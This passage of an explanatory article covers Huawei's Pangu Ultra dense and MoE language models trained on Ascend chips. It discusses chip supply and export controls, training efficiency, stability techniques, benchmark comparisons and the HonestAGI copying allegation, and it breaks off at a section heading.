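# Huawei's Pangu Ultra models trained on Ascend chips, and the HonestAGI dispute

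## Huawei's Ascend chips, earlier Pangu models and the measure of training efficiency

Pangu is a family of large language models from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and chips. In April and May 2025, Huawei published technical reports on Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that a model learns), and Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion. Huawei said it trained both entirely on its own Ascend processors, without Nvidia chips. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI used statistics of the weights to argue that a third, smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, was derived from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei denied the accusation, which did not concern the two Ultra models.

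### The chips and the export controls

An Ascend NPU (neural processing unit) is Huawei's processor for AI work, its counterpart to Nvidia's GPUs. Most of its speed comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, while vector units do the remaining arithmetic. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC made the first of the line, the Ascend 910, which appeared in 2019. In 2020 the US government ended that arrangement with its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which in effect stopped foreign factories that use American technology from making Huawei's chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2022 and October 2023 Washington widened its controls to all Chinese designers of advanced AI chips and restricted the sale of Nvidia's best processors in China.

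Huawei therefore had a home market short of Nvidia chips, but buyers doubted its own chips, more for training than for inference (running a finished model). *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried the Ascend chips and found them unattractive for training but respectable for inference. Software was part of the problem. Outside developers had spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while even Huawei employees reportedly found the Ascend equivalent, CANN, unstable and hard to use. A large model trained entirely on Ascend would counter such reports and also serve as advertising. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's Pangu Team offers both the model and the training system to commercial customers.

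The 910B, which Huawei began selling around 2022, is the most important chip generation here and comes in several versions. The table compares their theoretical peak speeds on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, with those of the older Ascend and two Nvidia chips. Speeds are in TFLOP/s (trillions of floating-point operations per second).

| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) |
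|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | up to 320 | 32 |
| Ascend 910B | 280 to 400 | 32 or 64 |
| Ascend 910C | up to 800 | 128 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | up to 80 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | about 989 | 80 |

The speeds of the 910, the 910B and the Nvidia chips come from CSET, and the row for the 910C comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 910C joins two 910B dies in one package. On paper, the best 910B is faster than an A100 and about two fifths as fast as an H100.

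A chip's rated peak speed depends partly on which operations are counted. Huawei rated its best 910 at 320 TFLOP/s and its best 910B at 400, but CSET found that a quarter of that gain came from counting the vector units' operations as well as the matrix units' for the newer chip. Counted the same way, the 910 would rate 340 TFLOP/s, about 6 percent more. The higher rating would lower any efficiency figure calculated as a share of peak speed by about the same proportion.

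### Who made the dies and the memory

Huawei designed these chips, but much of the supply was manufactured outside China, so "domestic" is misleading. CSET had attributed the 910B to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, before TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened one and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) from TSMC. Huawei responded that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the teardown. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

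Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei obtained 2.9 million TSMC dies through Sophgo, from about $500 million worth of wafers. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million. Patel, Nishball and Xie also write that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

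SMIC did make some of the dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* counts dies from both foundries in its estimate of 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But SMIC struggled to produce working dies. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910B's size, and a source told CSIS that only about 16 of them were fully functional.

The memory was foreign too. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, and the 910C samples carried HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had time to stockpile it. News of a coming US ban on HBM sales to China leaked in August 2024, and the ban took effect only in December. Patel and colleagues estimate the stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Only with the Ascend 950, in commercial use by September 2026, did Huawei turn to HBM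 of its own, according to the reference page *Ascend 910*. (The same page attributes the 910C's dies to SMIC; the teardowns are better evidence for the chips that anyone has opened.)

None of the teardowns examined the machines that trained the Pangu models. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made the great majority of 910B and 910C dies, so those machines most likely used TSMC silicon, but this is an inference from market shares. If it is correct, Huawei's claim to have trained without Nvidia chips could still be true, but a claim to have trained without foreign manufacturing would be false.

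The chips' origin also made them a legal risk for others. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025), BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, presumed that the design or production of the 910B, 910C and 910D had broken US rules. It warned companies worldwide that merely using such a chip without authorization could bring penalties. The route through an intermediary has also become harder to use. Washington tightened the rules for foundries in January 2025, and a further rule of November 2026 bars them from relying on a customer's word for a chip's performance. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in response (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

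### Earlier Pangu models, and where a model's weights come from

Huawei had already trained large language models on Ascend chips before 2025. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described a Chinese language model of up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of the original Ascend 910s. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained on 329 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 100 days with only 512 of these chips.

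PanGu-α is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. PanGu-Σ is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. Most MoE models use a small trained component, the router, to select the experts, but PanGu-Σ used a fixed random table. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. An MoE model can have many parameters but do little arithmetic per token, because only some of them are active. It saves no memory, however, because the chips must still store every expert.

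They also differ in their starting weights. Ren and colleagues started PanGu-Σ from the weights of the dense PanGu-α and extended them into experts. This is usually called upcycling, which means copying the layers of a trained dense model into the experts of an MoE model and then training further. Continued training is the broader term for any further training that starts from an existing model's weights. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the developer must supply the compute for everything the model learns.

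Upcycling one's own model, as Huawei did in 2023, is ordinary engineering, but HonestAGI alleged that Pangu Pro MoE had started from another developer's model. Training on Ascend chips would not rule this out, because a developer could load another company's weights onto the chips, train them further, and truthfully report that the training ran on Ascend.

### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

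No single chip can hold a model of this size during training. Ren and colleagues reckon that a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes for the parameters, their gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the records that the training algorithm keeps. That is 16 bytes per parameter. At the same rate Pangu Ultra's 135 billion parameters need about 2.2 terabytes, which would fill 34 chips of 64 GB before any text had gone through them. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

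- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text, and the groups combine their gradients after every step.
- Tensor parallelism cuts single weight matrices into pieces, so that several chips compute one layer together.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive blocks of layers to different chips, which hand their results down the line.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of an MoE model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

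All four kinds of parallelism require chips to exchange data, and a chip sits idle while it waits for that data. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so engineers usually keep it inside one server, while data parallelism can run over slower links.

In a pipeline, the last stage sits idle until the first batch of text has passed through all the others, and the first stage runs out of work while the last is still busy. This idle time is called the pipeline bubble. Engineers shrink it by splitting each batch into micro-batches that follow one another closely. *Pangu Ultra* gives the idle share under a common schedule as (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *n*), where *p* is the number of stages and *n* the number of micro-batches. Four stages and 12 micro-batches give 3/15, or 20 percent. The bubble grows with the cluster because more copies of the model share the same batch, so each copy gets fewer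 micro-batches.

### Model FLOPs utilization

How much of the chips' speed survives all this is what model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures. It is the share of the theoretical peak that goes into arithmetic the model itself requires:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

FLOPs here are floating-point operations, single multiplications or additions. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this figure from the two passes of training. In the forward pass, which processes the token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many, or four. A dense model with 10 billion parameters thus needs about 60 billion FLOPs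 per training token, as does an MoE model with 100 billion parameters of which 10 billion are active.

Meta, for example, reported training its dense model LLaMA 65B at about 380 tokens per second on each A100.

- Work per token: 6 × 65 billion = 390 billion operations.
- Work per second: 390 billion × 380 ≈ 148 TFLOP/s.
- MFU: 148 / 312 ≈ 47 percent.

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46 percent for the same run. The figures differ because the rule of six leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another.

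Two conventions affect what an MFU figure means. The first is that MFU excludes repeated computation, which is common because engineers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. The second is the period of measurement. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for steady running, but 18 percent when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. An MFU measured only over undisturbed steps leaves out the effect of restarts, which are routine on big clusters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days.

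The figures in that Meta report are a natural comparison for Huawei's, since Llama 3 405B is a dense model like Pangu Ultra. Meta trained it on Nvidia H100s. On 8,192 H100s, the same number of chips that Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, training ran at 430 TFLOP/s per chip, an MFU of 43 percent. On 16,384 H100s, MFU was 41 percent, or 38 percent with very long texts.

MFU measures each chip against its own peak, so it cannot rank chips by the work they do. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21 percent for Nvidia's B300, which peaks at 2,250 TFLOP/s. Each chip therefore delivered about 470 TFLOP/s, more than Meta's H100s did at 43 percent. The fastest version of the 910B peaks at 400 TFLOP/s, so even at an impossible 100 percent MFU it would deliver less than those H100s. Huawei reports an MFU of about 52 percent for Pangu Ultra, on chips with 64 GB of memory. If these were 910Bs, each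 delivered roughly 160 to 210 TFLOP/s, depending on the version, and Huawei needed two or three of them to match one H100 in Meta's cluster.

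## April 2025: Pangu Ultra, a dense model of 135 billion parameters

Huawei published *Pangu Ultra*, its technical report on the dense model, on 10 April 2025. The model has 94 layers and a hidden size of 12,288, which is how many numbers represent each token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend NPUs. In issue 409 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) called the design broadly similar to Meta's Llama 3, with changes to the normalization and the initial weights. Huawei made both changes to keep training stable in such a deep model.

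Huawei first trained the model on 12 trillion tokens of general text, then on 0.8 trillion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and then on 0.4 trillion tokens that included instructions and answers. Next, Huawei extended the length of text the model can handle to 128,000 tokens. Finally, it trained the model to reason at length before answering, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

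### Why deep models suffer loss spikes

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss normally falls smoothly, but in large runs it sometimes spikes. Engineers then usually go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the text that came just before the spike. *ZClip* (2025) cites a run with 540 billion parameters that had more than 20 spikes, each of which required a return to a saved copy. Spikes added 30 days to another run, which trained a model with 65 billion parameters.

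The usual explanation for the spikes concerns the gradients. In *Spike No More* (2023), Takase, Kiyono and colleagues assumed that spikes come from sudden growth of the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradients. Each layer of the model has two sub-layers: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each sub-layer adds its output to its input, a list of numbers, and passes the sum on. The input carried through unchanged is called the shortcut. The researchers concluded that keeping the gradient norm small requires small contributions from the sub-layers and a large shortcut.

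Depth makes these conditions harder to meet because gradients pass back through every sub-layer, and their effects multiply. Pangu Ultra has 188 sub-layers. If each enlarged the gradient by 1 percent, it would grow about 6.5-fold in total, and at 2 percent it would grow about 41-fold.

Watching the gradients is not enough to prevent spikes. In the training runs behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, the gradient norm clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it. A rise of one standard deviation in those steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. This fits the idea of sudden growth but leaves almost no time to react, which is a good reason to build stability into the model.

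### Depth-scaled sandwich normalization

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size. The kind used here, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by its root mean square and multiplies the result by a trained scale, γ. Most large language models normalize only what goes into each sub-layer (pre-norm), so the outputs can still grow. Sandwich normalization, which is older than Pangu Ultra, normalizes the output as well. Huawei's addition was to start γ at a small value that depends on the number of layers, *L*. For a sub-layer *F* and its input *h*, the rule is:

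$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma \cdot \frac{F(\text{Norm}(h))}{\text{RMS}\big(F(\text{Norm}(h))\big)}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{attention}} = \frac{0.283}{\sqrt{L}}, \quad \gamma_{\text{feed-forward}} = \frac{0.432}{\sqrt{L}}$$

With 94 layers, γ starts at 0.283/√94 ≈ 0.029 for attention and 0.432/√94 ≈ 0.045 for the feed-forward networks. Each sub-layer therefore initially adds only a small amount to the shortcut, as Takase and colleagues' conditions require.

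Dividing each output by √*L* cancels the effect of depth, because the sum of *L* independent outputs of equal size is √*L* times as large as one of them. At the start of training, the sum of all 188 outputs has a root mean square of about 0.52, and this would be the same in a model twice as deep. With a starting scale of 1, it would be about 13.7.

These are only starting values, because training adjusts γ. Huawei measured the scales at several points in training, up to 7 trillion tokens, and found that the output scales grew with depth. The early layers mostly passed their input on, while the later ones changed it more.

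Huawei tested the method in two experiments. In the larger one, it trained two models with 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using identical settings except that one had pre-norm and the other had the new normalization. The pre-norm model had large spikes and ended with lower scores. Because the new method both normalizes outputs and uses a small starting scale, this comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. To test the scaling separately, Huawei trained a thin model of 1.6 billion parameters with the full 94 layers, with and without the depth scaling. Ordinary sandwich normalization still produced some spikes, while the scaled version trained smoothly and reached a lower loss.

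### TinyInit

Huawei also changed the random weights that training starts from. Developers draw these from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation sets how large they are. Huawei's method, TinyInit, uses a standard deviation of √(1/(2*dL*)), where *d* is the hidden size and *L* is the number of layers. For Pangu Ultra this is about 0.00066.

The baseline in Huawei's experiment used two values, √(2/(5*d*)) ≈ 0.0057 and √(2/(5*dL*)) ≈ 0.00059. By convention, the smaller one applies to the matrices that produce a sub-layer's output, and the larger one to the rest. TinyInit thus barely changes the initial weights in the output matrices and makes most other weights about nine times smaller. Huawei compared the two schemes on Pangu Ultra itself after 102 billion tokens.

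| Test | Pre-norm (13B) | Depth-scaled sandwich norm (13B) | Usual initial weights (135B) | TinyInit (135B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tests, combined | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| Chinese tests, combined | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.538 | 0.537 |
| LAMBADA (English word prediction) | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.727 |
| WPLC (Chinese word prediction) | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.229 | 0.257 |
| MMLU (English exam questions) | – | – | 0.473 | 0.502 |
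| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | – | – | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| BIG-bench, altered by Huawei | – | – | 0.357 | 0.384 |

The gains are modest but appear on nearly every test. Huawei gives only one result per setting, so readers can't tell how much results vary by chance between runs. TinyInit's advantage was measured after 102 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the full training, and may have shrunk later.

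Huawei reports no loss spikes in the full run, although the conclusion of *Pangu Ultra* says only that there were no "significant" ones. Unlike *K2-Horizon*, the paper gives no numerical threshold for a spike. Huawei did not train a second model of this size with ordinary normalization, so the evidence that the new method prevented spikes comes from the smaller models.

At least one other developer, the American company Arcee, has adopted the idea. Its Trinity models used a simplified version with a starting scale of 1/√*L*, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). With 94 layers, that scale would be 0.103, two to four times Huawei's values. Arcee did not adopt TinyInit and changed several other parts of the design to improve stability, so its results are not a separate test of Huawei's method.

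### Keeping 8,192 chips busy

Huawei divided each layer among eight chips and the stack of layers into eight pipeline stages. One copy of the model therefore occupied 64 chips, and 128 copies filled the cluster. Each server held eight chips, so every layer fitted inside one server. Only the traffic between stages and between copies crossed the network, at 200 gigabits per second.

The first big loss of speed came from the pipeline bubble, the time chips spend waiting for other stages of the pipeline. With *p* stages and *n* micro-batches, each stage works for *n* time slots and waits for *p* − 1, so it is idle for (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *n*) of the time. A batch of 2,048 sequences, spread over 128 copies of the model, gives each copy 16 micro-batches. With eight stages, the chips would be idle for 7/(7 + 16) = 30.4 percent of the time.

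Huawei reduced this idle time by interleaving. Each stage received six short blocks of layers from different depths of the model, called virtual stages, instead of one long block. There were then 48 blocks of about two layers each, and every micro-batch went through the eight stages six times. The chips still waited seven slots, but each slot was a sixth as long. The useful work took 6 × 16 = 96 of these shorter slots, so the idle share fell to 7/(7 + 96) = 6.8 percent, the figure in *Pangu Ultra*. However, data must pass between stages about six times as often.

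After interleaving and some balancing of the load between stages, MFU, the share of peak speed spent on the model's own arithmetic, was about 43 percent. Without interleaving it would have been roughly 32 percent, if nothing else had changed. Huawei then raised it to "over 52%", mainly in these ways:

- **Overlapped communication.** Chips that share a layer must exchange partial results around each matrix multiplication, and normally the multiplication waits for the exchange. Huawei's MC2 technique cuts both jobs into small pieces, so that a chip can multiply one piece while it transfers another.
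- **Fused kernels.** A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip as one unit. Merging several operations into one kernel saves trips to the chip's main memory. Huawei did this for attention, normalization and several other steps.
- **Cheaper attention masks.** A training sequence often contains several unrelated documents, and a mask stops the model from connecting them. A full mask for 128,000 tokens would have more than 16 billion entries. Huawei's attention kernel works from a template of 2,048 by 2,048 instead.
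- **Even shares of long texts.** When several chips split one long sequence, documents of different lengths can leave some chips with much more work. Huawei divided each document separately so that every chip got a similar amount.

Huawei calls the increase from 43 to 52 percent a 9 percent relative improvement, but it is 9 percentage points, or about 21 percent in relative terms. Huawei does not say how much each technique contributed. Its final MFU is well above Meta's for Llama 3 405B, but the work done per chip is not.

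### An estimate of compute and training time

Training took about 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming 6 operations per parameter per token. This is about 28 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, close to Huawei's figure of about 29 percent.

Huawei does not give the length of the run, but it can be estimated from the MFU. The chips had 64 GB of memory, and *Pangu Ultra* refers to the documentation for the Atlas 800T A2, a server built around the 910B. According to CSET, the 64 GB versions of the 910B peak at 313 to 400 TFLOP/s. At 52 percent MFU, 8,192 of them would have taken between 73 and 93 days. Those peaks include the vector units, whereas *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives 294.9 TFLOP/s for the matrix units alone. If Huawei measured MFU against that figure, the run took about 99 days. Restarts, long-text training and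 the later reasoning training would add to these estimates.

The estimates imply 14 to 19 million chip-hours, or roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million per trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 hours per trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Huawei needed six to eight times as many chip-hours for the same amount of text. Much of the difference comes from the design of the models rather than the chips, because DeepSeek-V3 is an MoE model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so Pangu Ultra requires about 3.6 times as much arithmetic.

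### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

Huawei compared the finished model mainly with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3. It also included Hunyuan-T1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Tencent. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Pangu Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 | Hunyuan-T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.4 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
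| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.2 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.5 | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| Arena Hard (open-ended requests) | 91.5 | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 84.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |

Pangu Ultra's margins over R1 are too small to show that it is better. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a one-point difference is less than a third of a problem, averaged over repeated attempts. On MATH-500 the difference is half a problem. Even the largest gap, on GPQA Diamond, is about five of 198 questions, and a score on so few questions has a standard error of about three points. The results support the weaker claim that Pangu Ultra was about as good as R1 on these tests.

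Huawei stresses that R1 has many more parameters than Pangu Ultra. R1 has 671 billion in total but uses only 37 billion per token, so Pangu Ultra, which uses all 135 billion, needs more computation for each token. Pangu Ultra also has a large lead over other dense models, such as Mistral Large 2, which scored 11.0 on AIME, and Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 16.0, but neither had been trained to reason at length as Pangu Ultra had.

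Clark judged the model "competitive albeit not world-leading" and thought it was interesting mainly as proof that a large model could be trained on a Chinese-designed chip.

### The odd scores of the base model

Huawei also tested the base model, the version before reasoning training, and some of the results are hard to believe. Pangu Ultra scored 97.0 on RACE-High, a reading test made from English exams for Chinese high-school students, while Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 50 and 57. But on DROP, another reading test, Pangu Ultra scored about 20 points below the weakest of the three, and Huawei doesn't explain either result.

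The rivals' scores exactly match those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so Huawei very probably took them from there and tested only its own model. DeepSeek had tested all three rivals with its own software, using methods that varied from test to test.

| Test | Pangu Ultra | The three rivals | DeepSeek's scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-High (reading) | 97.0 | 50.3 to 56.8 | Perplexity |
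| C3 (Chinese reading) | 99.0 | 76.7 to 79.7 | Perplexity |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 99.0 | 84.8 to 89.2 | Perplexity |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 98.0 | 82.6 to 85.9 | Perplexity |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.4 | 84.4 to 87.1 | Perplexity |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 52.7 | 33.2 to 41.5 | Written answer |
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.1 | 53.0 to 65.2 | Written answer |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.3 | 83.5 to 89.3 | Written answer |
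| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 61.0 | 80.6 to 89.0 | Written answer |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. In perplexity scoring, as *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) describes it, the software calculates the perplexity of each possible answer and picks the lowest, without the model writing anything. Huawei says it instead scored most tests by exact match with the right answer. If its prompts listed the options and asked for a letter, the model could compare them, which is often much easier than scoring each option separately as a continuation of the text. This would explain why the gaps are so large on RACE and C3 but absent on MMLU, where the prompt usually lists the options anyway.

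Test format might also explain the DROP result. DROP's usual measure gives partial credit for overlapping words, so exact matching would lower the score. But format doesn't easily explain Pangu Ultra's leads of 11 points on Natural Questions and 16 on HumanEval, because DeepSeek also had the models write out their answers on those tests.

The training text may also have contained the test questions. RACE has been public since 2017, and school exams are common on the Chinese web. Huawei's researchers knew about such leakage, since they had altered BIG-bench to reduce it for the TinyInit experiment, but they left that test out of the comparison with rivals. Leakage would not explain the low DROP score, however, because DROP has also been public since 2019. Even without leakage, the instructions and answers in the last phase of training could have raised some scores by teaching the base model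 to answer in the expected form.

Another oddity is that 13 of the 28 base-model scores are whole numbers, when chance would produce about three. Huawei may have used samples of 100 questions for some tests. Samples that small would make the scores less precise but could not produce a gap of 40 points.

None of this establishes the cause, but it undermines Huawei's claim that the base model was the best of the four on most general English tests and all the Chinese ones, because the comparison mixes results from two different test set-ups. On mathematics, where the methods were probably more similar, Pangu Ultra matched DeepSeek-V3 on GSM8K, was slightly ahead on the harder MATH test (62.5 to 61.6) and was well behind on the Chinese test CMath (78.2 to 90.7).

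### A model for commercial customers

Huawei offered Pangu Ultra to commercial customers only, and there is no sign that it published the weights. *Pangu Ultra* has no linked model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Pangu models that Huawei released openly in mid-2025 were a 7-billion-parameter model and the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. Huawei later released the weights of a different model with a similar name, the 718-billion-parameter MoE model covered in its *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025).

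By June 2025 Huawei was already promoting the larger model, a 718-billion-parameter MoE, which it presented as its new language model at that month's developer conference (Developing Telecoms, *Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5*, 2025). No independent test of the dense model is known. Apart from claims in an anonymous letter of July 2025, all the evidence for its scores, efficiency and smooth training comes from Huawei.

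## May 2025 onward: Pangu Ultra MoE, its released weights and later models trained on Ascend

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presented Huawei's sparse model a month after the dense Pangu Ultra. The model has 718 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Pangu Ultra, but only 39 billion are active for each token, so it needs less than a third as much arithmetic per token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs.

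### Choosing the design by simulation

Huawei first tested designs on models with 20 billion parameters, because testing at full size would have taken too much compute. With the same amount of computation per token, 256 experts gave a lower loss than 64 or 128, while 512 reduced it little further. Adding a shared expert, which processes every token, also helped slightly.

Huawei then wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B. For each candidate design, it predicts how long a training step will take by adding up the time for arithmetic, memory access and communication. Huawei ran about 10,000 configurations through it, all with roughly 700 billion parameters.

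Huawei checked the simulator against two real runs. For a model with 4.2 billion parameters on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds per step, against a measured 3.40. For Pangu Ultra MoE, it predicted 15.49 seconds, against a measured 17.20. Huawei ran the second simulation after the training, so only the smaller test came before the choice of design. Both predictions were about 10 percent too low because the simulator assumes that work is perfectly balanced and that communication overlaps completely with computation. Huawei argues that this error affects all candidate designs equally and so doesn't change their ranking. That is plausible, but two measurements are weak evidence for it, since some candidates differed by only about 4 percent.

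The winning design has 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,680 and 256 routed experts, 8 of which process each token. In simulation, it processed training data nearly 15 percent faster than the same design with 66 layers. Wide matrices make better use of the 910B, which has a lot of computing power relative to its memory and network speed. The chip's matrix units work on 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so Huawei chose dimensions that still divide evenly into those blocks after the model is split across chips. The simulator measured only speed, so it could not show which of the 10,000 designs would learn best.

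### The resemblance to DeepSeek-V3

Huawei lists the eight fastest candidates. The first one listed has the dimensions DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the one Huawei chose differs from it only in hidden size.

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Hidden size | 7,680 | 7,168 |
| Routed experts (used per token) | 256 (8) | 256 (8) |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
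| Inner width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Total parameters | 718 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 39 billion | 37 billion |

Huawei's search effectively produced a version of DeepSeek-V3 that is 7 percent wider. The extra width accounts for the whole difference in size, since 671 billion × 7,680/7,168 ≈ 719 billion.

A similar shape does not show that two models share weights, because any developer can build a model to published dimensions and train it from random weights. The difference in width doesn't prove independence either. DeepSeek's matrices would not fit into Pangu Ultra MoE unchanged, but a developer could enlarge them. Only a comparison of the weights themselves could help settle the matter.

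### Uneven load on the experts

The router in an MoE model may send far more tokens to some experts than to others. All the other chips then have to wait for the ones that hold the busiest experts.

A common remedy is to cap the number of tokens each expert accepts and let the surplus skip the layer. Huawei tried a cap of 1.5 times an even share, which dropped about 6 percent of tokens in the 20-billion-parameter model and about 8 percent at 718 billion parameters. The cap also made the small model learn less well, and more so with 256 experts than with 64. Huawei therefore trained Pangu Ultra MoE without dropping any tokens ("dropless" routing) and dealt with the imbalance in two other ways.

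The first was a penalty added to the training loss:

$$\ell = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i* (scaled so that an even split gives 1), *p*ᵢ is the router's average score for that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's effect depends on which tokens are counted in *f*ᵢ. If *f*ᵢ covers a single text, the penalty pushes the router to spread that text's tokens over all the experts, which works against specialization. Averaging over the whole cluster constrains the router less but requires more communication. Huawei averaged over each expert-parallel group, a set of chips that split one collection of experts between them. With a weak penalty (α = 0.0001), the 20-billion-parameter model learned almost as well this way as with the wider average.

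Huawei also moved experts between chips during training to even out the load. A planning program forecast each expert's load from recent steps and looked for a more even placement. The chips then exchanged the experts' weights and training records. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE*, this can remove 80 to 90 percent of the load imbalance between devices, and it raised MFU by a relative 10 percent.

### Communication and memory

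Huawei split each layer's 256 experts over 32 chips in four servers, so a token that needs eight experts may have to travel to several servers. To reduce traffic over the slow links between servers, Huawei sent tokens in two stages. Each server first collects the tokens from the other three, which takes three transfers, and then distributes them internally over the fast links. Sending each token directly to its experts would take up to eight transfers per token over the slow links.

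The chips also computed during these exchanges. While one micro-batch waited for data in its forward pass, the chip worked on the backward pass of another. Huawei reports that 95 percent of the communication overlapped with computation this way. DeepSeek had used a similar method for V3, but Huawei's version avoids the second copy of the parameters that DeepSeek's requires.

Memory was also tight. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 718 billion parameters with their gradients and optimizer state take up about 11.5 terabytes, compared with 2.2 for Pangu Ultra. To save memory, Huawei recomputed selected operations rather than whole layers, choosing those that free a lot of memory for little extra computation. It moved some other intermediate results to the server's main memory and fetched them back shortly before the chip needed them.

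*Pangu Ultra MoE* gives the cumulative effect of four groups of measures on MFU. The last column applies these gains to the starting value of 18.9 percent.

| Measures, added one after another | Cumulative gain | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapped communication | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Less waiting for the host processor | 49.2% | 28.2% |
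| Fused kernels | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The third measure removes delays caused by an ordinary processor in each server, which has to launch every operation on the NPUs. If it falls behind, the NPUs sit idle. Removing these delays helped about as much as the memory savings and more than the overlapped communication. The table has no separate line for moving experts between chips.

### Testing the 30 percent

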